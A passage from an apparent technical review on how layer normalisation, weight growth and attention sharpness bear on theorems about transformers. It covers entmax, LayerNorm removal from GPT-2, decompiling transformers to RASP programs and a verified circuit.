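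Normalisation can place keys on a sphere, which suggests another law. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies keys spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. The critical inverse temperature grows as n^(2/(d−1)), where n is the number of keys, because adding keys shrinks the margins between those closest to the query. Well below the critical value, the head averages over many nearby keys. Around it, a few keys share most of the weight, and well above it, one key gets almost all the weight. Going from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens multiplies the critical value by 128 in three dimensions but by only 1.08 in 128 dimensions. The relevant d is the dimension the keys actually fill, which may be far smaller than the head size.

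*SharpDraft* (2026) applies length scaling to a small model that drafts text for a larger model to check. It multiplies the queries by a factor based on the number of keys. This is meant to preserve the share of attention on the top few keys. In a head with query-key normalisation, the factor has to come after the normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

### Sparse alternatives to softmax

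Entmax, which can assign a weight of exactly zero, makes hard attention possible at a modest margin. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, define the weight of a token with score sⱼ as

[(α − 1)sⱼ − t]₊^(1/(α−1))

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero and the threshold t makes the weights sum to 1. The best token gets all the weight when t equals (α − 1) times its score, minus 1. Every other token then gets exactly zero if its score is at least 1/(α − 1) lower. The required margin is 2 for α = 1.5 and 1 for α = 2, whatever the length. A head with query-key normalisation can easily reach these margins, so a hard-attention theorem can hold exactly for a normalised entmax head at temperature 1.

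Adding tokens that score below the threshold doesn't change entmax's weights. But if the number of tokens with scores near the maximum grows with the sequence length, entmax also spreads its weight among them. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore add a learned scaling factor of the form δ + β(ln n)^γ for each head. In a 120-million-parameter language model, different heads learned very different scalings, and a plain logarithm fitted many of them poorly. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, a model with scaled entmax reached 95.3% accuracy on a recall task with 65,000 tokens.

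These results apply to models that use entmax. Replacing softmax with entmax in a trained model creates a different model, so a proof about the entmax model doesn't cover the original.

### Keys that no query can select

A theorem in which a head can select any token also assumes that every key can get the highest score, but some keys can't. For example, if a head has the keys (2, 0), (−1, 1.73), (−1, −1.73) and (0.3, 0.1), the last key lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Because a score is a linear function of the key, at least one corner scores higher than the last key for every non-zero query. Brody and colleagues call such keys unselectable, and their cells in a power diagram are empty.

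Rescaling all the keys to the same length solves the problem. At length 2, the last key becomes (1.90, 0.63). Its score with the query (3, 1) is then 6.3, compared with 6.0 for (2, 0). Su and Liu note that with keys of equal length, the head selects the token whose key has the highest cosine similarity to the query. A query that points in the same direction as a key therefore always gives that key the highest score.

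Brody and colleagues trained four-layer language models of width 8 with and without LayerNorm's scaling step. Between 32% and 51% of the vectors entering each attention layer were unselectable without scaling, and none were with it. The researchers expect the effect to be weaker in larger models, since a vector is less likely to lie inside the convex hull of the others in a high-dimensional space.

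Their analysis omits the gain and bias, but the argument also works on the ellipsoid they produce, as long as no gain is zero. A more serious limitation is that the analysis covers the layer's input vectors before the key matrix is applied. In GPT-2 small, that matrix projects 768 dimensions to 64, and a point on a sphere can land inside the convex hull of the others after such a projection. Pre-norm alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a given head can select every token. Query-key normalisation rescales the keys after the projection, so a head can select any key whose direction differs from the others, although the model may never produce the query needed to do so.

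## Check whether the weights or the normalisation supply the missing scale

Normalisation limits the length of the vectors that a layer receives, but many limit theorems need only a large attention score or pre-activation, and large weights can produce either from a bounded vector. Normalisation can also supply the scale itself, because it lengthens very short vectors. A normalised network may therefore still come close to the limit that a theorem assumes.

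### Weight growth during training

Merrill and colleagues measured weight growth across 104 checkpoints from the pretraining of T5-base, a 2019 model with 220 million parameters. The norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) grew in proportion to √t, where t is the number of training steps. The norm grew faster in later layers than in earlier ones, but followed a √t curve in each. The weights of smaller models also grew, whether the models used pre-norm or post-norm.

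Under this trend, training four times as long doubles the weights, which multiplies the attention scores in the first layer of a pre-norm transformer by 16. Training would need a million times as many steps to increase the weights by a factor of 1,000, the factor the researchers used to approximate the saturated network.

They explain the trend by the direction of the training steps. If a step δ is perpendicular to the weights θ, then

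‖θ + δ‖² = ‖θ‖² + ‖δ‖²

If each training update has constant length and is perpendicular to the weights, the norm of the weights grows as √t. In T5, the cosine similarity between the updates and the weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell towards 0.

When normalisation makes the output independent of a matrix's scale, the loss has no slope in the direction of the matrix. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the matrix, and each gradient step increases its norm. Normalisation cancels the effect of this growth on the output, as query-key normalisation does for the query and key matrices. The total weight norm is therefore a poor measure of sharpness, which depends instead on the gains and the matrices whose scale still affects the scores.

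Merrill and colleagues prove that a network converges to its saturated version if all its weights diverge at the same rate, up to constant factors. The result also requires the direction of the weight vector to converge. As evidence that it does, they report that the cosine similarity between successive T5 checkpoints quickly approaches 1. But successive checkpoints can also become this similar when the direction never settles. For example, if every step has the same length and is perpendicular to all earlier ones, the similarity between the weights at steps 100 and 101 is 0.995, but between steps 100 and 400 it is only 0.5. Comparing checkpoints that are far apart would be a better test.

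### What similarity to a saturated network shows

Multiplying the weights of T5 and XLNet by 1,000 left their final-layer vectors with a high cosine similarity to the originals. The similarity was only 0.65 in RoBERTa's last layer, but 0.94 in the layer before it. Small language models with 38 million parameters reached 1.00.

A high cosine similarity can come from a single coordinate. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to three coordinates often dominate the similarity between token vectors. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose a vector has one coordinate of 180 and 767 others drawn at random with mean 0 and that standard deviation. Redrawing all 767 from the same distribution would give a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is about 0.99.

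The similarity between unrelated tokens gives a baseline. Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average similarity of 0.98 between random token pairs in XLNet's eleventh layer, and 0.75 in RoBERTa's last layer. By this measure, multiplying RoBERTa's weights by 1,000 changed its final vectors more than replacing a token with an unrelated one would, although the two studies used different texts. Merrill and colleagues used randomly initialised networks as their baseline, which doesn't correct for dominant coordinates if these develop during training.

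Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero and found that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity are not the ones that most affect predictions. They recommend standardising each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) before comparing vectors. For a theorem about hard attention, comparing each head's attention weights before and after scaling is more direct.

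Merrill and colleagues examined individual heads in the small models and found that most attended either to about one position or to about 41, the average number available. But they counted positions after scaling the weights, so a head that attends to one position in their count may attend to several in the original network.

### Why training can sharpen attention without limit

*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li et al., 2023) studies a single attention head with one trainable query p. In each training example, one token's value vector is the most useful for predicting the correct label. Softmax never gives this token all the weight, so increasing p's norm can always reduce the loss further.

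They prove that gradient descent then makes the length of p go to infinity, if the value weights are fixed and the other tokens in each example are equally useful. With only one training example, the direction of p also converges, to the solution of

minimise ‖p‖ subject to p · (k_best − kₜ) ≥ 1 for every other token t

This direction gives the largest margin for a given length of p. In the general case, they prove only that a suitable starting point leads to a direction that separates a locally best token from its competitors.

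In one of the paper's examples, the best token has the key (−0.1, 1) and the others have (0, 0) and (1, 0). The solution points along (−0.1, 1), and the margin is about equal to the length of p. The best token gets a weight of 0.99 when p has length 5 and 0.9999 when it has length 10.

Normalisation does not prevent this growth, because the theorem holds for any fixed keys, including normalised ones. Tarzanagh and colleagues also show that training a weight matrix on a fixed query vector is equivalent to training p directly, so the matrix can grow while the vector it multiplies stays the same length.

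The growth is slow, however. In this model, the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−margin), so with a constant step size the margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. A context of 128,000 tokens requires a margin 4.9 larger than a context of 1,000 tokens, and reaching it would take about 128 times as many steps. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient, can increase the margin faster.

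### Weight decay and limits on scores

Weight decay stops the growth once it shrinks the weights as fast as the gradient grows them. Suppose the gradient lengthens p by exp(−R) per unit of time, where R is both the length of p and the margin, and weight decay shortens it by λR. The length settles at 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and at 5.2 for λ = 0.001. With two tokens, the better one then gets an attention weight of 0.97 or 0.995, respectively. Longer keys would give a larger but still finite margin.

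Merrill and colleagues also tested weight decay by training small transformers for one pass through the Wikitext-2 dataset. Strong decay prevented the weights from growing. They report that growth is likely at a decay of 0.01, PyTorch's default for the AdamW optimiser, but they also place the threshold for preventing growth between 0.001 and 0.01, so the default may be close to the threshold.

Evidence from newer models is less direct. Sun and colleagues found that removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation, but they did not report its effect on attention scores. Veličković and colleagues found a wide range of score spreads in Gemma 2B. Heads in the same model can therefore differ greatly in sharpness, so an average over the whole model cannot classify any one of them.

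Some models also limit attention scores directly. A soft cap replaces each score s with M · tanh(s/M), where M is the cap. With M = 50, scores of 60 and 40 become 41.7 and 33.2, so their ranking stays the same but the margin between them falls from 20 to 8.5. With this cap, the margin can still be as large as 100, far more than the 16.4 that guarantees a weight of 0.99 among 128,000 tokens.

A cap also changes the saturated network. If the weights grow without bound, both of these scores approach 50, as does every other positive score, and the tokens with positive scores share the attention equally. A theorem that assumes the head selects the highest-scoring token in this limit is therefore wrong for a capped head. Another method shrinks the query and key matrices during training whenever a score gets too large. It leaves the trained network's attention formula unchanged, so the usual limit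 still applies.

### How normalisation magnifies small differences

Before applying the gain, LayerNorm multiplies the differences between coordinates by 1/√(σ² + ε), which is at most 1/√ε, the factor of 316 mentioned earlier. PyTorch's RMSNorm has a smaller default ε, so its maximum is about 2,900.

Normalisation magnifies typical vectors in trained models much less. Dividing √d by the average residual stream lengths that Gupta and colleagues measured gives factors of 0.17 for GPT-2 XL, 1.4 for Llama-2-7B and 5.3 for Llama-3-8B. But the factor can be large for unusually short vectors. The shortest length that Kashyap and colleagues recorded was 0.2. At width 768 and an ε of 0.00001, LayerNorm would magnify a zero-mean vector of that length by a factor of 127.

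*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* uses this magnification in its transformer for parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. Let n be the number of tokens, including a start token at position 0, and let k be the number of 1s. Without normalisation, the network works in three steps:

1. A head that attends equally to all tokens computes k/n.
2. At each position i, a feed-forward layer compares k/n with i/n. It outputs 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise.
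3. One head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more to even positions. Subtracting their outputs shows whether position k is odd or even.

When n is even, the result is

s = ±2 tanh(c) / n²

with a plus sign if k is odd. The constant c sets how strongly the heads prefer odd or even positions. The sign of s is always correct, but s shrinks quickly as the string gets longer.

An extra layer can enlarge it by putting s and −s in two coordinates and zeros in the rest, then applying LayerNorm. With ε = 0, the first coordinate becomes ±√(d/2) however small s is. The table shows the size of this coordinate when such a layer, of width 18, follows the three steps above with c = 1.

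| Tokens | s before LayerNorm | After LayerNorm, ε = 0 | After LayerNorm, ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.00015 | 3 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000015 | 3 | 0.00048 |

If the network applies a sigmoid to this coordinate, then with ε = 0 its confidence in the correct answer is 95% at every input length. With ε = 0.00001, its confidence is 93% for 10 tokens and 51% for 100. Making the output weight about 6,200 times larger would restore 95% confidence for 1,000 tokens, but then the weights would be supplying the missing scale.

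Normalisation also magnifies rounding errors. With 1,000 tokens, the feed-forward layer has to distinguish a k/n of 0.500 from 0.501. The 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds both to 0.5, and no later normalisation can recover the difference. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2026) derives a bound on LayerNorm's rounding error for a given input and shows that the bound falls as ε increases. Raising ε therefore makes the computation more stable but lowers the maximum magnification.

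### The trade-off between magnification and weights

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that a transformer needs large weights or strong magnification to compute some functions on long inputs. They use a function's average sensitivity S, which for yes-or-no functions is the average number of input symbols that would flip the answer if changed. On n symbols, S is n for parity, about √n for majority, and 1 for a function that depends only on the first symbol. Their inequality is

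C · E[B²] ≥ S / √(n log n) − H/n

where H is the number of attention heads and E is the average over all inputs. To get B, take the largest magnification of any token in each layer, add 1, and multiply the results across layers. C depends on the weights. For parity, the right-hand side grows roughly as √(n / log n), so C or B has to grow with the input length.

The inequality is another limit guarantee that gives little information at finite size, because C grows exponentially with the size of the key and query matrices. In a two-layer network of width 128, the size used in most of the experiments, C includes a factor of about 10²²² if the product of those matrices in the second layer has a spectral norm of 1. Such a network can satisfy the inequality at any practical length without strong magnification.

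The finite-size evidence comes from experiments in which Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on parity, varying the learning rate and weight decay. Among models trained on the same input length, those with smaller weights had more magnification. Longer inputs required larger weights or more magnification.

In training runs on strings of 25 symbols, the magnification rose slightly when the models learned the task. Weight decay then shrank the weights while the magnification grew exponentially. Small weights therefore don't prove that a network is far from a sharp regime, because normalisation may be supplying the scale.

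Solutions that depend on this kind of scale are fragile. Hahn and Rofin prove that for a transformer that computes parity and is wide relative to its depth, tiny random changes to the weights cause large errors on long enough inputs. When they added small random noise to the weights, the mean squared change in the output grew by about 0.05 per symbol for parity and 0.002 for majority. Models that computed the parity of each prefix in turn stayed robust at around 300 symbols. All these results concern transformers without causal masking, so they may not apply directly to GPT-type models.

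### Using normalisation to compare numbers

In other constructions, normalisation removes an unwanted scale. An attention head that averages over i tokens computes a count divided by i, so the same count gives different numbers at different positions. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) solves this with a layer-norm hash, which normalises the vector (x, y, −x, −y) to length 1. If x is z/i and y is 1/i, where z is the count, the factor 1/i cancels and the result depends only on z. Two hashes have a dot product of 1 if their counts are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so a hard-attention head can find the token with a matching count.

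*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) uses the same hash for positive integers. It gives the formula as (z, 1, −z, −1)/√(z² + 1), but the divisor has to be √(2z² + 2) for a hash's dot product with itself to be 1.

The hash solves the problem of different scales but leaves very small margins. The angle between the hashes of z and z + 1 is about 1/z², so their dot product is about 1 − 1/(2z⁴).

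| Count to match | Margin over the next integer | Factor needed for a margin of 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0029 | 3,900 |
| 10 | 0.000041 | 280,000 |
| 100 | 0.0000000049 | 2,300,000,000 |

A margin of 11.5 guarantees a weight of 0.99 among 1,000 tokens. Even with perfect hard attention, 32-bit arithmetic would round the dot product for 100 and 101 to 1, which ties with an exact match. A theorem that uses this hash shows what a normalised transformer can do with hard attention and enough precision, but a softmax head would need enormous weights to match this for large counts.

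### Padding that cancels normalisation

The construction with a large constant K described earlier passes a single number through LayerNorm almost unchanged. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization*, do the same for whole vectors by adding coordinates before the normalisation. Suppose h has N coordinates, and we append a large constant M. After RMSNorm, multiplying the first N coordinates by M/√(N + 1) gives

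h / √(1 + ‖h‖²/M²)

This approaches h as M grows. If h has length 10, the result is 0.5% too short when M is 100 and 0.005% too short when M is 1,000.

LayerNorm needs two extra coordinates, M − s/2 and −M − s/2, where s is the sum of the coordinates of h. The padded vector then has a mean of zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. The error again shrinks as 1/M².

Ni and colleagues use such padding to approximate any one-hidden-layer network by a slightly wider network with normalisation. The error depends on the activation function and where the normalisation is placed.

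| Position of normalisation | Extra coordinates for RMSNorm | Extra coordinates for LayerNorm | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the activation function, with a gain | 1 | 2 | 1/M² |
| After an unbounded activation function, such as ReLU | 1 | 2 | 1/M² for RMSNorm, 1/M for LayerNorm |
| After a bounded activation function, such as tanh | r | 2r | 1/r |

The rate in the first row assumes that the activation function is nowhere infinitely steep. In the last row, the activation function can't output an arbitrarily large M, so the construction uses many copies of moderate values instead.

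In the worst case, RMSNorm needs at least one extra coordinate and LayerNorm needs at least two. RMSNorm maps all points on a ray from the origin to the same output, so without the extra coordinate it loses the difference between them. Ni and colleagues prove that if a normalised layer with fewer coordinates is used to reproduce every point in a ball of radius 1, its error is at least 0.5 at some point.

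*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) represents every value as a vector with equal numbers of 1s and −1s, which has mean 0 and variance 1. LayerNorm leaves these vectors unchanged, apart from the effect of ε.

These constructions help transfer theorems of the form "some transformer can compute this function" to normalised architectures. A theorem about a particular trained network does not transfer in the same way, because that network may not contain the padding. The proofs by Ni and colleagues also cover only one hidden layer, with ε = 0 and no residual connections. Extending them to deeper networks would require a bound on how the errors accumulate.

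Massive activations can have a similar effect on the tokens that have them. In the earlier example, with one coordinate fixed at 3,000, RMSNorm multiplies the other coordinates by a factor within 0.011% of a constant. But that factor may be very different for a token without a massive activation.

### Check a given model

One can test whether a head's weights make it sharp enough by multiplying its recorded scores by 2 and then by 10, and comparing the head's outputs. With two tokens and a score margin of 6, doubling the scores raises the top weight from 0.9975 to 0.999994, so the head is already close to hard attention. With a margin of 1, the top weight rises from 0.73 to 0.88, so the head still splits its attention between the tokens. Multiplying the final scores, after any cap or query-key normalisation, tests the zero-temperature limit for that head without the side effects of scaling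 the whole network.

Recording σ² for LayerNorm, or the mean square m for RMSNorm, for every token at every normalisation shows how much each normalisation magnifies its input. The factor is 1/√(σ² + ε), with m in place of σ² for RMSNorm. Its largest value matters more than its average, because a construction like the one for parity may depend on a single token. Baek tracks a related indicator in each layer, which is σ²/ε multiplied by the width and the relative precision of the number format. In Baek's tests on GPT-2, an estimate of rounding error that combines attention, LayerNorm and residual effects correlated positively with the measured error in all 18 runs.

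Raising ε from 0.00001 to 0.001 tests whether the model uses strong magnification, because it lowers the maximum factor from 316 to 32. A vector of average length in Llama-2-7B has a mean square of about 0.48, so its normalised length would change by only 0.1%. If the model's answers still change substantially, some computation probably depends on much shorter vectors.

You can look for padding by comparing the divisor √(σ² + ε) or √(m + ε) across the vectors the theorem covers. If the divisor stays within 1% of a constant, replacing it with that constant changes each normalised vector, before any bias is added, by at most about 1%.

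## Check proofs that remove or linearise normalisation

Some proofs leave normalisation out, as Su and Liu's polyhedral model does. Others replace a network's LayerNorm with a linear operation, so that each layer's input can be treated as a sum of separate contributions. Whether such a proof applies to the original network depends on how much the replacement changes it.

### Replace the divisor with a constant

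Of LayerNorm's steps, only the division by √(σ² + ε) is nonlinear. The other steps can move into the neighbouring weight matrices without changing any output. If a constant s replaces the divisor, the whole operation becomes a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

(xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) · γᵢ + βᵢ → (xᵢ − μ) / s · γᵢ + βᵢ

Ignoring ε, the new output before the bias is added is σ/s times the old one, so the replacement is exact only if every token's vector has the same spread σ at that point in the network.

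Replacing normalisation with a constant scale factor, matched to the average vector length that Gupta and colleagues recorded, would make the longest vector entering the attention layer about 30 times too long in GPT-2 XL and 74 times too long in Llama-2-7B.

Much smaller differences can change which token a head attends to most. Without biases, the replacement multiplies the score of token i for token j by σᵢσⱼ/s². Suppose one token has a score of 10 and a divisor 5% below s, and another has a score of 9.5 and a divisor 5% above s. If the query's divisor equals s, the scores become 9.5 and 9.98, so the head now attends more to the second token.

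### Remove LayerNorm from GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues removed every LayerNorm from the four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). Removing them all at once damaged the models beyond repair, so the original GPT-2 models do not satisfy the constant-divisor assumption.

The researchers instead removed one normalisation at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. At each removal, they fixed s at the average divisor over recent tokens, then trained for a few steps until the loss settled. They first removed the normalisations before the feed-forward layers, then those before the queries and keys, then those before the values, and lastly the final normalisation.

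They also added a penalty to the training loss that trains the model to meet the assumption. The penalty is a constant times the average of (σ − σ̂)² at the final normalisation, where σ̂ is the average divisor, excluding first tokens and end-of-text markers, whose vectors are unusually long in GPT-2. GPT-2 small needed 300 training steps (about 157 million tokens), and GPT-2 XL needed 800 (about 413 million).

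The table compares each model with a control that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. The last column uses the Pile, a more varied text collection, excluding sequences with tokens that never appear in OpenWebText.

| Model | OpenWebText loss with LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Increase | Increase on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
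| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

An increase of 0.067 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 6.5%. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

These averages don't reflect rare but enormous errors. On the unfiltered Pile, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm was 130, compared with 2.47 for the control. Three of the 10,000 text samples caused almost all of the difference. They contained characters or combinations of characters that the fine-tuning data lacked, such as a line break followed by a tab in source code. The loss on single tokens reached 5 million.

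A final LayerNorm would have prevented this because it limits the logit gap, and the loss on any token is at most ln K plus the largest gap, where K is the vocabulary size. At GPT-2 XL's width of 1,600, the earlier bound on the gap is 40‖u‖ plus a bias term, where u is the gain-weighted difference between two output vectors. A loss of 5 million would therefore require ‖u‖ to be about 125,000. Without the normalisation, this bound no longer applies, so the theorems about very large inputs become relevant again.

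### What changes inside the model

Removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact. This method estimates how much a component, such as an attention head, contributes to a logit by dividing the component's output by LayerNorm's divisor from the original run. But deleting the component would also change the divisor. Suppose a logit is 50/10 = 5 and a head supplies 20 of the 50. Direct logit attribution gives the head 20/10 = 2. If deleting the head lowers the divisor to 8, the logit becomes 30/8 = 3.75, so the head's direct effect is 5 − 3.75 = 1.25.

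Baroni and colleagues measured this error for every head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences. In the original model, the error averaged 49% of the size of the direct effect. It averaged 58% in the fine-tuned control and zero in the model without LayerNorm.

A second method, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if an activation from one prompt replaced the corresponding activation in another. Some researchers had blamed its errors on LayerNorm, but the errors were about the same without it. The likely causes are the other nonlinear parts, such as softmax and the feed-forward layers.

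The removal also disabled a mechanism that the original models use. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" in its last feed-forward layer. Their outputs hardly affect the differences between logits directly, but they lengthen the residual stream vector, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and shrinks all the logits. If the divisor doubles, a gap of 4 between the logits of two tokens becomes 2, and the probability of the likelier one falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The extra length has no effect once the removal makes the divisor constant.

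To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. The loss changed in the original model but not in the version without LayerNorm, so a proof that these neurons never affect a prediction could be correct for the altered model but false for the original. The altered model was also more confident, with an average prediction entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86.

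Removing LayerNorm also changed the first token's vector and how much attention it receives. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the vector's length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, whereas without LayerNorm it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%.

The 2025 paper concludes that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concludes only that these models can perform comparably without it. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion, because a model that can learn to work without LayerNorm may still have been using it before it was removed.

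### Turn a transformer into a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) use linear normalisation to translate a transformer into a readable program in D-RASP. D-RASP is their version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. A D-RASP program can compare tokens or positions, average over them with softmax, apply a function at each position, and convert the results to logits.

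The linear layer norm assumption holds if a constant can replace the divisor in every LayerNorm with a negligible change in the network's outputs. The theorem needs a stricter version, in which the replacement doesn't change the outputs at all. By the theorem, any GPT-2-style transformer that meets this condition has a D-RASP program with the same outputs on every input up to the model's maximum length. The proof constructs the program from the weights.

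The first attention layer shows where the proof uses linearity. Its input at position i is Etᵢ + Ppᵢ, where tᵢ and pᵢ are vectors with a single 1 that marks the token and the position, and E and P are the embedding matrices. If LayerNorm is linear, it can be absorbed into the query and key matrices. Leaving out biases and the constant scaling, the attention score is

(Etᵢ + Ppᵢ)ᵀ A (Etⱼ + Ppⱼ)

where A combines the query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives four terms, each of which is a lookup table. For example, EᵀAE has one entry for every pair of tokens. The head then outputs weighted averages of the token and position vectors, multiplied by known matrices, and the same expansion works in the next layer.

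Real LayerNorm also divides each term by σᵢσⱼ. This divisor depends on the token and its position together, so a table indexed only by tokens can't represent the first term.

The assumption makes the D-RASP program readable, but some program would exist even without it. The functions applied at each position can be arbitrary, so one of them could compute LayerNorm exactly. Its output would be an ordinary activation vector, though, so later steps would operate on unlabelled coordinates instead of tokens and positions.

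The exact translation is still far too long to read. It has 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer model with four heads per layer, trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string. The number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, and each head compares every pair of variables it receives. In the last layer, four heads comparing 2,000 variables account for 16 million lines.

Huang and colleagues then prune the program. Keeping the original model's weights fixed, they learn which connections they can replace with constants and, at the same time, a constant divisor for each component that reads a normalised vector. For the most-frequent-symbol model, three lines remain: average the token vectors to get each symbol's frequency, use the frequencies as logits, and apply softmax. For a one-layer model trained on the same task, pruning reduced the 56-line translation to an equivalent three-line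 program.

### The 90% criterion

The theorem assumes exact equality, but the experiments use a looser test. A program counts as faithful if, on at least 90% of randomly sampled inputs, it gives the same prediction as the original model at every position where the model was trained to make one. If an input has 100 such positions and errors are independent, this requires agreement at about 99.9% of positions. Passing still does not prove equivalence, because a program can pass while disagreeing with the model on one input in ten.

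The researchers trained small models on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, at least one model still worked on the longer strings. The models that worked on the longer strings, and no others, passed the linearisation test.

Models for 14 of the 17 formal languages worked on longer strings, but the method recovered programs for only nine of those 14. One of the five failures was a model for correctly nested brackets with a maximum depth of three.

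| Maximum depth | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Linearisation succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 100% | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 100% | No |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 256 | 98.3% | Yes |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 256 | 97.4% | Yes, after further pruning |

The depth-3 task lies between two tasks whose models passed, and its model has the same size and perfect accuracy as the depth-2 model. The difficulty of the language therefore doesn't explain the failure. The table has only one trained model for each depth, so another depth-3 model might pass.

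### Does the assumption select the easy cases?

Huang and colleagues defend the assumption on two grounds. When it holds, they can compare the program directly with the original model, and it tends to hold for models that generalise to longer inputs, the models that earlier theory predicts will have short programs. On this view, little is lost by excluding other models, because they would have no short program to find.

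In another experiment, they kept LayerNorm intact and pruned the models that had failed linearisation. Most still needed a large share of their connections to match the original outputs, so nonlinear normalisation was not the only obstacle to a short program.

But the models that generalise are not always the ones that yield programs. The researchers trained ten models, differing only in random seed, on a copying task in which every pair of adjacent symbols is unique. All ten generalised, but only seven yielded programs. On another task, which interleaves three majority problems, none of the ten models generalised, but two yielded programs.

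Good performance on short strings doesn't guarantee that a model can be linearised either. Six models were nearly perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer strings. When the researchers restricted the comparison to the training lengths, three of them could be linearised, but the other three still matched on almost no inputs. The constants that work for the first three fail on longer strings, so any claim based on them has to state a maximum length.

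The assumption therefore selects easier cases. That is reasonable for testing whether generalising models contain simple programs, although when the method fails, as with the depth-3 model, it is unclear whether no simple program exists or the method missed it. The selection is a bigger problem for someone who has to assess a given model, because models that fail on unfamiliar inputs are often the ones that most need checking.

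Huang and colleagues motivate the assumption by citing the experiments that removed normalisation from GPT-2. Those experiments show that a language model can be fine-tuned to satisfy the assumption, not that language models already do. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple RASP program, but suggest that parts of one might be.

### A verified circuit without normalisation

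Somani removed normalisation so that a solver could exactly check his circuit for choosing closing quotation marks, described at the start. The original model was the size of GPT-2 Small and was trained with two unusual components: sparsemax attention (entmax with α = 2) and LeakyReLU, a piecewise linear activation function. Over 5,000 training steps, Somani replaced all 25 LayerNorms with constant-divisor versions, then merged these into the neighbouring matrices.

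Removing normalisation raised the loss by 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056. A comparable model with standard attention, GELU and LayerNorm had a loss of 3.134, so the other changes raised the loss more.

Somani first tried a piecewise linear substitute for LayerNorm, which raised the loss by 0.184 at GPT-2 scale. In a small model, the solver's checks were often inconclusive because small changes to a vector could move it into a different linear piece. A matching model without normalisation passed the same checks.

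The final circuit connects the token embeddings to the first feed-forward layer, that layer to one attention head, and that head to the logits. Removing any one of these three connections changes the choice of quotation mark on 640 of the 1,280 prompts.

Without a final normalisation, each logit is a linear function of the final vector r, so one can calculate exactly how far r can move before the choice changes. Let y be the chosen token, ℓₜ the logit of token t and uₜ its output vector. If every coordinate of r can shift by at most ρ, the gap between y and t can shrink by at most ρ times the sum of the absolute coordinates of u_y − uₜ, written ‖u_y − uₜ‖₁. The certified radius is therefore

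ρ = min over t ≠ y of (ℓ_y − ℓₜ) / ‖u_y − uₜ‖₁

For example, let r = (0.4, 0.2), and let the single and double quotation marks have output vectors (2, −1) and (0.5, 0.5). Their logits are 0.6 and 0.3, so the gap is 0.3. The output vectors differ by (1.5, −1.5), and the absolute values of its entries add up to 3, so the radius is 0.3/3 = 0.1. Moving r to (0.3, 0.3) produces a tie, and no smaller shift does.

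Across the 1,280 prompts, the smallest radius was 0.01515 and the median was 0.0226, so the proved tolerance of 0.01 is valid on every prompt. A radius is meaningful only relative to the size of r, because doubling r and halving all the output vectors would double the radius without changing any logit.

This formula can still hold with a final normalisation that adds no bias. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so we can multiply the gain into the output vectors, then subtract each vector's mean for LayerNorm, and use the same formula. If there is a bias, the formula is exact only if the bias's contribution to the logit gap cancels. Earlier normalisations are harder to keep in this kind of proof. Somani calculates the circuit's vectors as exact fractions, but LayerNorm's square root is usually irrational.

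### Why the proof covers only the altered model

After removing normalisation, Somani also replaced the query-key calculation in two attention heads with fixed programs that select tokens by their identity and position, then retrained the heads' value and output matrices. Only one of these heads is in the final circuit. Somani explicitly does not claim that the original heads implement the program.

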